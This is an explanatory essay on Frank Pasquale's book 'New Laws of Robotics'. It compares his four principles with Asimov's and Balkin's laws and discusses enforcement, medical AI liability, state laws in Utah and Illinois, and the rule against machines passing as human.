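# Frank Pasquale's New Laws of Robotics

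## From Asimov's Three Laws to Pasquale's four

*New Laws of Robotics: Defending Human Expertise in the Age of AI* (2020) is a book by the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale on how law should steer artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. Pasquale proposes four short principles for the people who build and run them. He took their form from the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for his stories in the 1940s. Asimov's laws remain the best-known rules for robots.

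Pasquale taught at Brooklyn Law School when the book came out and moved to Cornell in 2023. His previous book, *The Black Box Society* (2015), attacked the secret algorithms of banks, search engines and credit bureaus. In *New Laws of Robotics with Frank Pasquale* (2020), an episode of the podcast Money on the Left, the hosts asked about his background, and he began with his parents. His father lost his job in the steel plants, then delivered pizzas and clerked at Walgreens. His mother took reservations for a car rental company whose managers could listen in at any moment. Throughout the new book, Pasquale returns to the question of who gets to work and on what terms. He told Lawrence Joseph in an interview for the magazine *Commonweal* that after *The Black Box Society* he wanted to offer more than criticism, so he looked for fields in which AI already makes human jobs better. *New Laws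 of Robotics* covers medicine, education, journalism, credit scoring, policing and war, and its last chapter discusses fiction, film and art.

### The two sets of laws

Asimov set out his Three Laws in the 1942 short story "Runaround". Slightly shortened, they run:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break rule 1.
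3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break rule 1 or rule 2.

Under Pasquale's four laws, robotic systems and AI

1. should complement professionals, not replace them;
2. should not counterfeit humanity;
3. should not intensify zero-sum arms races;
4. must always indicate the identity of their creators, controllers and owners.

Pasquale uses "professionals" broadly to mean people who have some say in how their work is run and owe duties to the common good, and he includes many unionized workers. A machine complements professionals when it makes their labor more valuable. Counterfeiting humanity means passing a machine off as a person, or imitating human feeling, speech or appearance to deceive. A zero-sum arms race is a contest for relative position in which each side spends more and neither ends up ahead.

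Pasquale told Joseph that hundreds of authors and institutions have written more detailed standards since Asimov, but that he liked the simplicity of Asimov's laws and wanted something people could remember. He did not want to keep their content. He described the borrowing as "a nod and a farewell" to the philosopher Evan Selinger in Brooklyn Law School's *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021).

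Pasquale complains that Asimov's laws look clear-cut but are hard to apply. His example, in the book excerpt *The New Laws of Robotics*, is the driverless car. Such cars could prevent many thousands of road deaths a year, but they could also put hundreds of thousands of paid drivers out of work. May a government ban them for that reason, or slow their adoption? Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, to let them come to harm. If losing a livelihood counts as harm, the law forbids both putting the cars on the road and keeping them off it, since people would die in crashes that the cars would have avoided. The ranking of Asimov's laws doesn't help, because both harms fall under the same law. Someone has to decide how much a job weighs against a life, how fast the change should come and who looks after the drivers. Statutes, regulations and court cases can address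 such questions in far more detail than three sentences can, and Pasquale wants his laws to guide that kind of lawmaking.

Applying Pasquale's first law to driverless trucks requires deciding whether driving is a profession. In the slides for a September 2020 book talk, *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), Pasquale put transport among the "paradigm cases for rapid automation", along with logistics, mining and agriculture. He holds that machines may take over dangerous or degrading work if the current workers get fair pay and a route into another role. But in an interview with Sandeep Vaheesan that same month, *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, he asked what it would look like for workers in logistics, agriculture and mining to unionize, professionalize and demand a greater say over new technology. Truck drivers who did that would come close to being a profession in his sense, and the first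 law would begin to protect them.

### From the robot to the people behind it

Pasquale's laws are for the people who build robots, whereas Asimov's are instructions to the robots themselves, which in the stories carry them in their "positronic brains". Pasquale told Selinger that Asimov takes for granted robots that nobody can tell from people and then tries to stop them from hurting anyone. Pasquale doubts that anyone should build such robots, and he wants a large and widely spread group of people to control robotics.

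Pasquale had worked out this change of addressee in an exchange with Jack Balkin, the founder of Yale's Information Society Project. In October 2016 Balkin gave a lecture at Ohio State University called "The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data". In the summary he posted on his blog, Balkin argues against what he calls the homunculus fallacy, the false belief that a little person sits inside the robot or program and has good or bad intentions. The people in the business or government behind the program use it to exercise power over other people, and a law addressed to the program does not reach them. Gorgoni (2020), in *Stay Human*, reports that Balkin also said in the full lecture that people who treat a machine as a stand-in for a human tend to shift the blame onto it. Balkin compared the machine to the golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, and argued that the law should target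 the rabbi who made it.

Balkin's own three laws are as follows:

1. Those who operate robots, algorithms and AI agents are "information fiduciaries" toward their clients, customers and end-users. They owe them good faith and fair dealing, much as a lawyer owes a client.
2. Private businesses that are not information fiduciaries still have duties toward the general public.
3. The central public duty is not to be an "algorithmic nuisance". A firm may not use its superior data and computing power to push the costs of its business onto everyone else, as a factory does with its smoke.

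Pasquale replied to Balkin in "Toward a Fourth Law of Robotics", published in the *Ohio State Law Journal* in 2017. The abstract, which a law blog reprinted in *Turing and a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017), calls Balkin's proposal a "regulation of regulation" and offers a fourth law to keep Balkin's three viable.

Pasquale's reasoning, as Gorgoni reports it, starts from a doubt about compensation. The comparison with pollution suggests a cost-benefit approach, in which someone adds up the harm and the firm pays for it. Pasquale objected that analysts can calculate harm in very different and biased ways, and that people can't always put a price on the alarm they feel when algorithms change their relations with one another. He wanted to supplement the calculation with deontological duties, which hold regardless of its result. He also held that giving reasons is part of what a legal decision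 is, so an accurate prediction can't replace one. All of this requires a human being who can answer for the machine. His fourth law therefore requires a robot to always indicate the identity of "its creator, controller, or owner". Gorgoni calls this a meta-principle underpinning the other three laws, which seems right, because Balkin's duties are of little use to an injured person who can't find out whose algorithm did the damage. Pasquale wanted engineers to provide for this from the start, for instance by building logs into the machine, an approach he called "responsibility-by-design".

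Of the four laws under discussion in 2017, only the fourth reached the book, where it kept its number but its "or" became "and". Pasquale replaced Balkin's three laws with his own. He was already arguing for the idea behind his third law in May 2019, when *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (Onians, 2019) reported from Vatican City his view that spending on military robots should buy some advantage that enemies can't immediately cancel out.

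### What was new

Others had proposed parts of this before Pasquale. In 2011 two British research councils, one for engineering and the physical sciences and one for the arts and humanities, issued five principles for the designers, builders and users of robots. In the text, reprinted in *M5 Readings*, they dismiss Asimov's laws as fictional devices. They argue that no robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, and that the people who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law". Balkin made the same shift from robots to people in his lecture five years later. Two of the British principles are that people should always be able to tell a robot from a human and that they should be able to find out who is legally responsible for each robot. These are in substance Pasquale's second and fourth laws, although his fourth goes further by requiring the robot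 itself to identify its creator, controller and owner.

Even before the British councils, the Bulgarian writer Lyuben Dilov included a similar rule in his 1974 novel *Icarus's Way*, requiring a robot to establish its identity as a robot in all cases. Some years after Pasquale's book, Dariusz Jemielniak proposed in *IEEE Spectrum* a fourth law to add to Asimov's three, forbidding robots and AI from deceiving people by impersonating a human being.

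Other writers keep Asimov's text and change only who must follow it. Hedlund and Persson, in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, consider how much safer we would be if humans obeyed the Three Laws. De Cooman and Petit (2023), however, question in *Asimov for Lawmakers* whether AI legislation should mention Asimov at all, given that his stories describe how his laws fail.

The British list has no counterpart to Pasquale's first law, and its only counterpart to his third is a principle against robots whose main purpose is to kill or harm. Under its five principles, a hospital could replace all its nurses with safe, clearly labelled machines, and two trading firms could keep outspending each other on faster software. Pasquale objects to both on grounds of what he calls political economy, asking who will hold power over a field once the machines are in it. If the goal is a robot doctor,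 he told Joseph, a few rich firms will have an outsized say about the future of medicine, because few others can afford the data. This concern about power is his main addition to the earlier sets of laws, more than his rules on disguise and identification.

### No ranking and no ban on harm

Asimov's laws are strictly ranked. A robot must obey unless obeying would hurt someone, and it must protect itself only when doing so conflicts with neither of the other duties. Pasquale's laws are not ranked and have no "unless" clauses.

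They also contain no general ban on harm. A warehouse robot that crushes a worker's hand may break none of the four if it shows who made it, runs it and owns it. Ordinary safety and liability law covers such injuries, and the fourth law helps the worker find the right defendant. The omission fits Pasquale's remark to Selinger that he shares Asimov's concern for human welfare but also wants "democratized human power", which is what his four laws are mostly about.

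Pasquale does not rank his laws, which matters when two of them conflict. He names finance among the fields in which AI should assist human experts, but he also describes high-frequency stock trading as an arms race for speed. Suppose a company sells a tool that lets human traders react to a price change slightly sooner than the traders at the next bank. The tool complements professionals, as the first law requires. But soon every bank has to buy it and none keeps its lead, so under the third law the tool should not exist. A regulator could ban it without strictly breaking the first law, which doesn't require anyone to build anything, but she would be withholding the kind of help to professionals that the first law is meant to promote. Lawyers are used to working without a ranking, since constitutional rights seldom have one either and judges weigh them case by case, but the outcome then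 depends a good deal on who does the weighing.

### Who would enforce them

Pasquale's main worry is that one program, written by somebody far away, will replace the judgment of many doctors or teachers who each have local knowledge. He calls this a "mental monoculture". In *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, a review in the *Duke Law & Technology Review*, Chad Squitieri shares the worry but argues that a single set of federal rules for every profession would also be a monoculture. He finds that Pasquale says little about who should enforce the laws, but leans toward federal enforcement. Pasquale calls for "dedicated regulators", warns against crippling federal agencies, and in an interview pointed to the independent agencies of the New Deal as a model. Squitieri does not think that professional associations can enforce the laws voluntarily either, because an association that insists on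 human workers raises its members' costs, and competitors who use machines will undercut them.

Pasquale gives two examples of what he fears losing. In the first, a federal official might decide that machines should take over the dangerous or degrading work of coal miners in West Virginia and fishermen in Massachusetts, while a local official may know that some of them value it as the work of their parents and grandparents. The second is speed limits, which states and towns now set for human drivers. Once national rules govern the software of driverless cars, the people of Topeka, Kansas, could lose their say over how fast traffic passes their houses.

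Squitieri would divide the work like this:

- **First law:** the states, because they already oversee the licensed professions and know how local practice differs.
- **Second law:** professional associations under state authority. They already punish members for deceit, and they could adapt a national model rule, as state bars do with the rules of the American Bar Association.
- **Third law:** the federal government. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and a state might let a company headquartered there collect more data than its rivals elsewhere.
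- **Fourth law:** the states to begin with, since they have experience with driver's licenses and license plates. The federal government could follow once the technology has matured and the results are in.

Squitieri's division is persuasive for the first law, where local knowledge matters most. Elsewhere, his point about data collection weakens his argument. A state that would relax its privacy rules to please a local company might also relax its rules on labelling or impersonation, and a chatbot can reach users in all fifty states wherever its maker is based. Squitieri relies on competition between states to produce good policy under three of the laws but fears it under the other, and he doesn't explain why it wouldn't also weaken regulation under those three.

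The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wanted stronger central enforcement. In his review, *Humanizing Automation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he praised the book highly but found its closing sections soft, calling principles "insubstantial weapons" against some of the most profitable companies in history. He asked which government agencies could rein in the technology giants, with deadlines and penalties, and what insurers, auditors and professional societies should do.

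Pasquale partly answers each of them. In passages of the book that Squitieri cites, he argues that legislators can't foresee every situation, so regulators with access to expert advice should fill in the detail and consider requiring audit logs in the machines. Local entities may develop their own standards within rules that one or more nations have harmonized. Much of the daily work would fall to the professions. He told Money on the Left that he wanted "governance beyond the sphere of government itself", and gave the example of a teachers' union that resists exam-surveillance software on behalf of students as well as its members. In the book he describes human control over AI as a kind of subsidiarity that is "more functional than territorial". Subsidiarity is the principle that the most local body able to handle a matter should handle it. Pasquale, like Squitieri, therefore wants to disperse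 authority, but among occupations rather than places.

He made his most concrete proposal in the conversation with Selinger, where he suggested that software engineers should need a license. An engineer who took part in an egregious scam or a manipulative design could lose it, as a doctor can for harming patients on a drug company's behalf. A whole staff could then refuse an unethical project by pointing to the risk to their licenses. He said the law would have to require licensing, because otherwise an employer can always find someone willing to replace the objector. Losing a license is at least the kind of penalty Shneiderman asked for, and since American states license the professions, the proposal would probably give them much of the role Squitieri wants for them. But it includes no agency or deadline, and the penalty would fall on engineers and only indirectly on their employers.

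## AI in medicine and the rule against replacing professionals

Licensing would turn software engineering into a profession. Pasquale's first law is meant to keep the systems those engineers build from replacing existing professions. He sees a profession as a bargain in which workers get a say over their work and owe duties to the common good in return. He told Money on the Left that a 1964 article by the sociologist Harold Wilensky, "The Professionalization of Everyone?", inspired him to limit the law to professions. He hopes the work left to people as machines advance will come with the job security, education and responsibility that professionals have now.

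### Why keep the professionals

One of Pasquale's three reasons for the law is that people disagree about what counts as success in a profession, so an algorithm built to maximize a number may maximize the wrong one. Pasquale's article on medical liability, *The Price of Autonomy* (2024), gives the example of a patient who could have a risky or experimental knee operation to improve her chances of running again. The right choice depends on how much running matters to her and how much risk she will accept. Squitieri cites another example from Pasquale's earlier work. Poorer patients do worse after organ transplants, possibly because of difficulties that come with a low income. A program that learns from past results may therefore recommend against treating them. Even if its prediction is accurate, a doctor could have good reason to reject its advice.

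Pasquale also expects companies to redefine a field to fit their products. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured form of talking therapy, is easier to automate than other kinds, so a firm that sells therapy software has a motive to present CBT as the whole of therapy.

Another reason is power, since only a few rich firms could build a robot doctor. Many more can build tools that help doctors, and Pasquale told Joseph these developers are more likely to be doctors' partners than their bosses. The last reason is that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves.

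Only this last reason concerns the workers' satisfaction. The other two would hold even if doctors disliked their jobs, and they are the main reasons in medicine, since a surgeon's enjoyment of operating doesn't justify keeping him on if he is dangerous.

### Which jobs to automate

Pasquale would let machines do dangerous or degrading work but protect jobs that "are, or ought to be, fulfilling vocations". He says robotic meatcutters make sense, but robotic day care "gives us pause". He leaves the question open for hotels. He told Money on the Left about the Henn-na, a Japanese hotel where robots check guests in, carry their bags and clean the rooms. He said one country might automate all its hotels this way, while another might keep human staff because they know the area and their union jobs pay well.

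Squitieri's coal miner and fisherman value their dangerous work because their families have always done it. This test doesn't settle whether such jobs should be automated, because Pasquale doesn't say whether danger or fulfillment matters more. Fulfillment also varies among miners, but a decision to automate a mine affects them all. The words "ought to be" could also mean that an employer should improve a degrading job instead of automating it.

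The bargain gives a firmer test. Unionized miners and organized truck drivers could pass it, while a man who fishes alone would have a weaker claim. But the law would then protect workers according to how well they had organized.

### Software that warns and software that decides

Pasquale's model of a good medical tool is clinical decision support software, which monitors a patient's condition and prescriptions and warns of dangerous combinations. If a doctor orders the blood thinner warfarin for a patient who already takes aspirin, the software warns that the two together can cause bleeding. The doctor can then change the order, or keep it if the patient needs both.

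Pasquale wants software that warns doctors about possible mistakes to be neither overbearing nor a "quiescent watcher of practitioners". If it warns about everything, doctors learn to click past the warnings, and if it warns about too little, they might as well not have it. He therefore wants doctors, nurses and pharmacists to be able to criticize it and have it adjusted continually. Squitieri points out that this work takes them away from their patients, which costs money, so governments may have to pay for it.

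Complementing professionals has to mean more than keeping them employed, because a tool can leave a doctor in charge and still make her work worse. Pasquale's example is the electronic health record. Doctors had to collect far more data for it without being paid for the time, which contributed to burnout.

If a program blocks a doctor's order and she can't override it, Pasquale considers her replaced, even though she is still present, because the program's decision is final. In *When medical robots fail*, published by Brookings, he argues that the law on who pays for mistakes should change once a machine replaces a doctor in this way.

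If the software only warns the doctor, Pasquale would apply negligence, under which a party pays for harm only if it was careless. A patient harmed by a wrong warning could sue both the doctor and the software company, but would have to show that the company had been careless, for instance by failing to update its drug data. The doctor might still bear most of the blame, because American courts tend to hold the skilled user of a device responsible.

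Pasquale would apply strict liability if the software decides. Under this rule, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If the software blocks two drugs that a patient needed, its maker, distributor and retailer may all have to pay.

Pasquale gives several arguments for strict liability, the harsher rule. Medicine has long required a competent person to supervise new technology, and he regards a product that removes that person as defective. He also wants to slow down hospitals and companies that would replace doctors too early to save money. His best argument concerns patients left out of the training data. A diagnostic program might match human doctors on average and still fail members of a minority group. Under negligence, the company could defend itself by citing the average, and the injured patients would get nothing. Under strict liability, it would have to pay them,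 which gives it a reason to find better data.

Pasquale assumes that medical staff can't follow the reasoning of a machine that replaces a colleague. A reviewer of the book on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, warns that some technical specialists may find his discussion of this opacity "glib". The reviewer argues that medical AI is "a set of relatively well-understood predictive modelling techniques". That description fits the risk scores of 2020 better than it fits large language models, whose developers can't fully explain how the models reach an answer. The reviewer still finds Pasquale's legal analysis valuable, because doctors now carry the legal risk while the software takes away their freedom to decide.

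### What the liability rule does

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. A clinic can replace a doctor with an AI for one simple kind of visit and save $15 each time. The doctor's errors cost patients an average of $20 a visit. Nobody can prove that the doctor or the AI's maker was careless, so neither pays damages under negligence law. If the maker has to pay damages, it adds them to the price it charges the clinic.

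Suppose first that the AI's errors cost patients $40 a visit. Replacing the doctor saves $15 and adds $20 of harm, a net loss of $5. Under a negligence rule, the clinic replaces the doctor anyway, because it keeps the $15 and the patients suffer the harm. Under strict liability for the AI, the clinic would pay $40 to save $15, so it keeps the doctor.

If the AI's errors instead cost only $18, the AI is both cheaper and safer, and replacing the doctor would bring a total gain of $17. But strict liability adds $18 to the clinic's costs, more than the $15 the AI saves, so the clinic again keeps the doctor. This liability rule blocks the better service because it makes the AI's maker pay for all of the AI's errors while nobody pays for the doctor's.

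| | AI's errors cost $40 | AI's errors cost $18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's gain per visit, negligence for both | +$15 | +$15 |
| Clinic's gain, strict liability for the AI only | −$25 | −$3 |
| Clinic's gain, strict liability for both | −$5 | +$17 |
| Gain to clinic and patients together | −$5 | +$17 |

Strict liability for doctor and AI alike would give the clinic the right incentive in both cases, but it would overturn malpractice law, and Pasquale does not propose it. Once an AI's record clearly matches or exceeds the existing standard of care, he would have the government pay the damages or provide cheap insurance. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $3 a visit would be enough. He also mentions a no-fault fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which draws on a tax on each dose.

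The legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposes a simpler rule, which would hold suppliers liable only for negligence if they can show that their machine is safer than a reasonable person. His rule would also admit the $18 AI and stop the $40 one. But Pasquale's rule would compensate patients injured by the safer machine, while Abbott's would do so only if they proved negligence. Pasquale replies that Abbott's approach suits cars better than medicine, because medicine will need experts to guide the technology for a long time. That is a good reason to keep a strong medical profession, but a weaker reason to require a doctor at every visit.

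Companies could also avoid strict liability by adding an override button that no doctor has time to use. Pasquale recognizes that manufacturers may keep a human "in the loop" to deflect blame, and he wants courts to examine the company's conduct even then. But the patient would again have to prove carelessness. The sedation machine Sedasys, which US regulators approved in 2013, shows how limited supervision can be. It adjusted a patient's dose by itself, provided someone trained in general anesthesia was immediately available on site. Pasquale counts this as a secondary form of complementing professionals, but he doesn't say how many machines one such person may cover.

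### Ten years after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that medical schools "should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years. In Issues in Science and Technology, Ben Shneiderman used Pasquale's first law to answer him, arguing that radiologists do much more than search for tumors.

American schools kept training radiologists, and in 2025 they offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology, Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The average radiologist earned $571,000 that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists,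 who operate the scanners but are not the doctors who read the images.

Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs but closer to right about the technology. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that AI systems now detect abnormalities, measure tumors and move urgent scans up the queue, and that some draft a preliminary interpretation. Demand for radiologists has grown alongside these tools, as Pasquale would hope. But licensing, malpractice law and insurers' payment rules also keep radiologists reading scans, and we can't tell from the employment figures how much of the demand would remain without those rules.

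In radiology, Pasquale worried about cheap labor as much as machines. In the book excerpt *Hitting the Books*, he recalls that radiologists who wanted to avoid night shifts began sending images to remote "nighthawk" services. Hospitals then looked for the cheapest readers in the daytime too. He thinks richer scans and genetic data call for longer training and closer contact with the rest of the medical team, but the market was rewarding the opposite.

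### Doctors alone, AI alone and both together

Whether a doctor with AI does better than AI alone depends on the task. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors five written cases that called for decisions about treatment and care. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. They scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored within 0.9 points of the doctors who used it, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. In the same group's 2024 trial on diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it, while doctors with access to it scored barely higher.

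These results are evidence against the idea that human and machine together always do best. The doctors did better with the AI than without it, but not measurably better than the AI did alone. The models of late 2026 are also far stronger than GPT-4. However, whoever wrote the cases had already questioned the patient and picked out the relevant facts.

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use chatbots without a professional's help. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use. When given the full descriptions, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35%, no better than those using their usual sources.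 Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answer. A doctor or nurse could help with both problems, and so could a chatbot that asks better questions.

The most extensive evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or a new routine in which an AI first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the new routine found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, with 44% fewer readings. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone. The results support Pasquale's first law in one sense, because a radiologist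 still saw every image and found more cancers. But the AI also replaced the second reader in most cases. Pasquale's distinction between helping professionals and replacing them is harder to apply when AI takes over part of a job rather than all of it.

Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill to correct it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the centers found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before they introduced it and 22% afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. The finding is still relevant to Pasquale's claim that the ultimate "backup system" for a robot surgeon is a skilled human one. Wu makes the same point about trainees, who can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice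 the machine's mistakes.

### When the AI is better or the doctor is missing

If AI alone proves best at some medical task, and everyone agrees on what counts as doing it well, Pasquale's argument that success is contestable loses most of its force. Only his concerns about power and meaningful work remain. Those concerns are real, but acting on them could mean that a patient's tumor is missed. Pasquale qualifies the rule himself. He writes that machines should help doctors and not replace them "for the short to medium term", and that in some routine work the difference between helping and replacing may become one of degree. His offer of public insurance for AI with a proven record also implies that replacement is sometimes right. The law works best as a presumption that good evidence can defeat, though its wording contains no such exception.

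In a footnote, he also concedes that countries with too few doctors may decide that strict liability is too harsh: "if there is no viable human alternative, why discourage direct access to a machine?" He adds that many richer countries must acknowledge their own responsibility for the shortages. The argument for leniency should also apply to a rural American county with no psychiatrist, which he doesn't discuss. He fears that such exceptions will become permanent. A government that accepts AI because there is no doctor has less reason to pay for one later. He predicts in *Hitting the Books* that purely automated diagnosis will come first to people with cheap insurance, who would get "last year's medicine at last year's prices".

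### Utah and Illinois

American states have moved both toward and away from the rule against replacing professionals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a program that began on October 5, 2026, and lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

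Under Pasquale's test, the AI complements the doctor for the first 100 patients, because she makes the final decision, and replaces her from the 101st. His liability rule would change from negligence to strict liability at that point. The pilot also produces the record on which he says public support for a replacement should be based. Acne is a sensible place to start, since people largely agree on what clear skin looks like and a mistake with a cream seldom does lasting damage.

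Illinois, by contrast, restricted AI therapy in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not use it for therapeutic conversations with clients or let it make treatment decisions by itself. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Religious counseling, peer support and self-help material are exempt. Nevada had passed a similar restriction two months earlier.

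The Illinois law comes close to enacting Pasquale's first law, and therapy fits his reasons well, because client and therapist often have to work out together what would count as getting better. But under his liability rule, a company with a safe product could insure itself against damages and go ahead, whereas in Illinois it can't offer the service however good its record elsewhere. The ban hurts people who can't find or afford a therapist, because they can't use such a product instead.

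### Paying for human work

*A World Ruled by Persons, Not Machines*, the economist Chappe's 2021 review of the book, examines how Pasquale would fund keeping people in medicine, teaching and care. Chappe places him between two gloomy forecasts, one in which machines make most workers unnecessary and another in which productivity stagnates and workers drift into badly paid service jobs. She finds his alternative convincing as economics because rich households save more of each extra dollar than poor ones. If the owners of machines collect the income workers used to earn, people buy less and growth suffers.

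Many economists say health care and education have a "cost disease", becoming relatively more expensive because nurses and teachers can't speed up their work as factories can. Pasquale thinks care and teaching will need humans indefinitely, and his remedy is "to have the state pay for it". He told Money on the Left that he had looked after both his parents without pay toward the end of their lives, and would have liked the state to provide a professional for some of that work.

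To fund this, Pasquale draws on modern monetary theory, whose supporters hold that a government with its own currency can't run out of money, so inflation, rather than the deficit, limits its spending. Chappe is sympathetic but doubtful. She notes that the theory is controversial and that investors and economists already feared inflation after the pandemic. Central banks usually fight inflation by raising interest rates, which makes it more expensive for governments and companies to service their large debts and could push some into insolvency. She credits Pasquale with admitting the problem and suggesting taxes, bank regulation and measures against bubbles in particular sectors, and she thinks a definite answer would be premature.

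American inflation reached 9% in June 2022, about a year after her review, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply. Pasquale's plan could reach this limit early because health care is already short of trained people. More public money would not quickly supply the 600 technologists the Bay Area lacks, and much of it would go to higher pay for existing technologists until new ones were trained.

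## Machines that pass as human and the duty to name who is behind them

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Its voice sounded human, and the people who answered had no way of knowing they were talking to a computer. Many viewers objected, and Google promised the assistant would identify itself. A year later Pasquale gave Onians the example of Duplex and called the rule against counterfeiting humanity the most important of his laws.

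In *Las nuevas leyes de la robótica*, the Spanish edition of the book, Pasquale (2024) objects in particular to the assistant's "ums" and "ers". A hesitant voice sounds deferential, which hides the power of the company behind the call, and it makes a robocall sound like an ordinary inquiry. A salon loses little by answering one such call, but Pasquale imagines automated call centers making them in huge numbers.

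### Counterfeit people

Pasquale compares the programmers of deceptive chatbots to counterfeiters. Once enough forged money circulates, genuine money loses value, and he expects the same to happen to human relationships if machines may freely imitate people. By this reasoning, deception can harm people who never meet the machine. Suppose 1,000 voters write to a senator about a bill, and a lobbying firm's software adds 9,000 letters from voters who don't exist. If the senator's staff can't tell them apart, each letter has a one in ten chance of coming from a real voter, and the staff will sensibly give less attention to all of them.

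He told Joseph that skilled programmers with rich backers could deploy millions of such "replicants." Websites were already producing photographs of nonexistent people that could be used as profile pictures for many fake accounts. These accounts could fake popular enthusiasm or rage, or flood a hashtag such as #BlackLivesMatter until the people who rely on it can no longer use it to talk to each other.

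Pasquale also expected that building robots indistinguishable from humans would require widespread surveillance of people. He was only partly right about written language, because chatbots learned to write like people mostly from text that was already online. But private information has another use in chatbots that pose as friends, because they seem closer to users the more they remember about them.

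His remaining argument is moral. He argues that a human face or voice calls for respect and concern, while a machine has no such claim on our conscience. Imitation is therefore unfair as well as deceptive, because the company benefits from seeming to take a personal interest when nobody does. A customer who hears a sympathetic voice on an insurer's complaints line may wait longer and settle for less.

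Pasquale contrasts a robot toy with a robot classmate. The Dragonbot is a plush dragon that talks through a cell phone inside it. A child can leave it in a closet for days, or take out the phone, and nobody is hurt. A robot classmate would take a role that only people have held. Ignoring a human classmate can hurt them, and children learn to care about others partly by discovering this. A child could learn to feel for the robot too, but its apparent feelings depend on a program that someone could have written differently.

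### Disclosure or a ban on imitated feeling

The second law could be a duty to disclose or a ban on imitating human feeling. A duty to disclose would let a chatbot tell a lonely man that it missed him, provided he knows it is a chatbot, while a ban would forbid this even if he knows.

Some of Pasquale's remarks support the milder reading. He told Joseph that people can have plenty of robot services and entertainment as long as they know robots provide them: "It's only the fakery that I want to stop." His comparison with money also supports it, since a banknote with "specimen" printed across it cheats nobody. Other remarks support the ban. In the Brooklyn Law School interview he told Selinger that anger, sympathy and loss depend on having a body, so research meant to convince people that a robot feels them is dishonest. His classroom example also goes beyond disclosure, because he objects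 to a child having a mechanical classmate even though she may know it is a machine.

Pasquale has allowed exceptions for robots that look human. In 2019 he told Onians that they were acceptable only where the task made it "totally necessary", and named care robots and sex robots. In the book he adds that some people may prefer such replacements in private life and that the law should respect their choice. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with a general ban on imitated feeling, because people who live with such robots are especially likely to become attached to them. He also told Joseph that care is only real if the carer could abandon it, which rules out a care robot. The exceptions make more sense if the ban depends on the setting, so that adults may choose an imitation at home but hospitals, schools and employers may not give one to people who need a person.

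Ben Shneiderman thought little would be lost by banning humanlike robots. In Issues in Science and Technology, he pointed out that they had consistently failed in the market, partly because copying human movement is inefficient, much as flapping wings would be for an airplane. The argument doesn't apply to speech, since people like chatbots largely because they can talk to them as they would to a person.

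### Cannon's objections

In *What Robots Can Do*, Lincoln Cannon (2020), a transhumanist who wants technology to enhance human beings, rejects the second law outright. He argues that knowing which messages come from machines won't protect anyone from manipulation, because people already manipulate each other and Pasquale's first law would give them better tools for it. He would rather develop decentralized methods for checking whether material is trustworthy, whoever or whatever made it. He likens the second law to an ad hominem argument, which judges a statement by its speaker, and even to racism.

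Pasquale's remark about replicants is the best available reply. One human liar can say only so much, while a company can run a million copies of a program. When 10,000 accounts call for a boycott, the call carries weight only because of their number, and nobody can assess it without knowing how many of them are people. Cannon's point holds for arguments, which are good or bad whoever makes them, but not for petitions and product reviews, which count only because each signature or review comes from a real person. Cannon is right, though, that the second law does little about a human propagandist who writes with an AI's help.

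Cannon also calls the line between human and machine a prejudice. He argues that software has a body too, made of silicon, and that we can't be sure machines don't feel anything now or won't in the future. In the *Commonweal* interview with Joseph, Pasquale bases the line on shared experience. He says that people need some common ground of perception before they can discuss values, and that nobody can program a human being not to mind neglect. This explains why we find human feelings easier to trust, but it doesn't prove that machines have none. Pasquale was more careful with Selinger, telling him that if AI has any experience, it is fundamentally different from ours.

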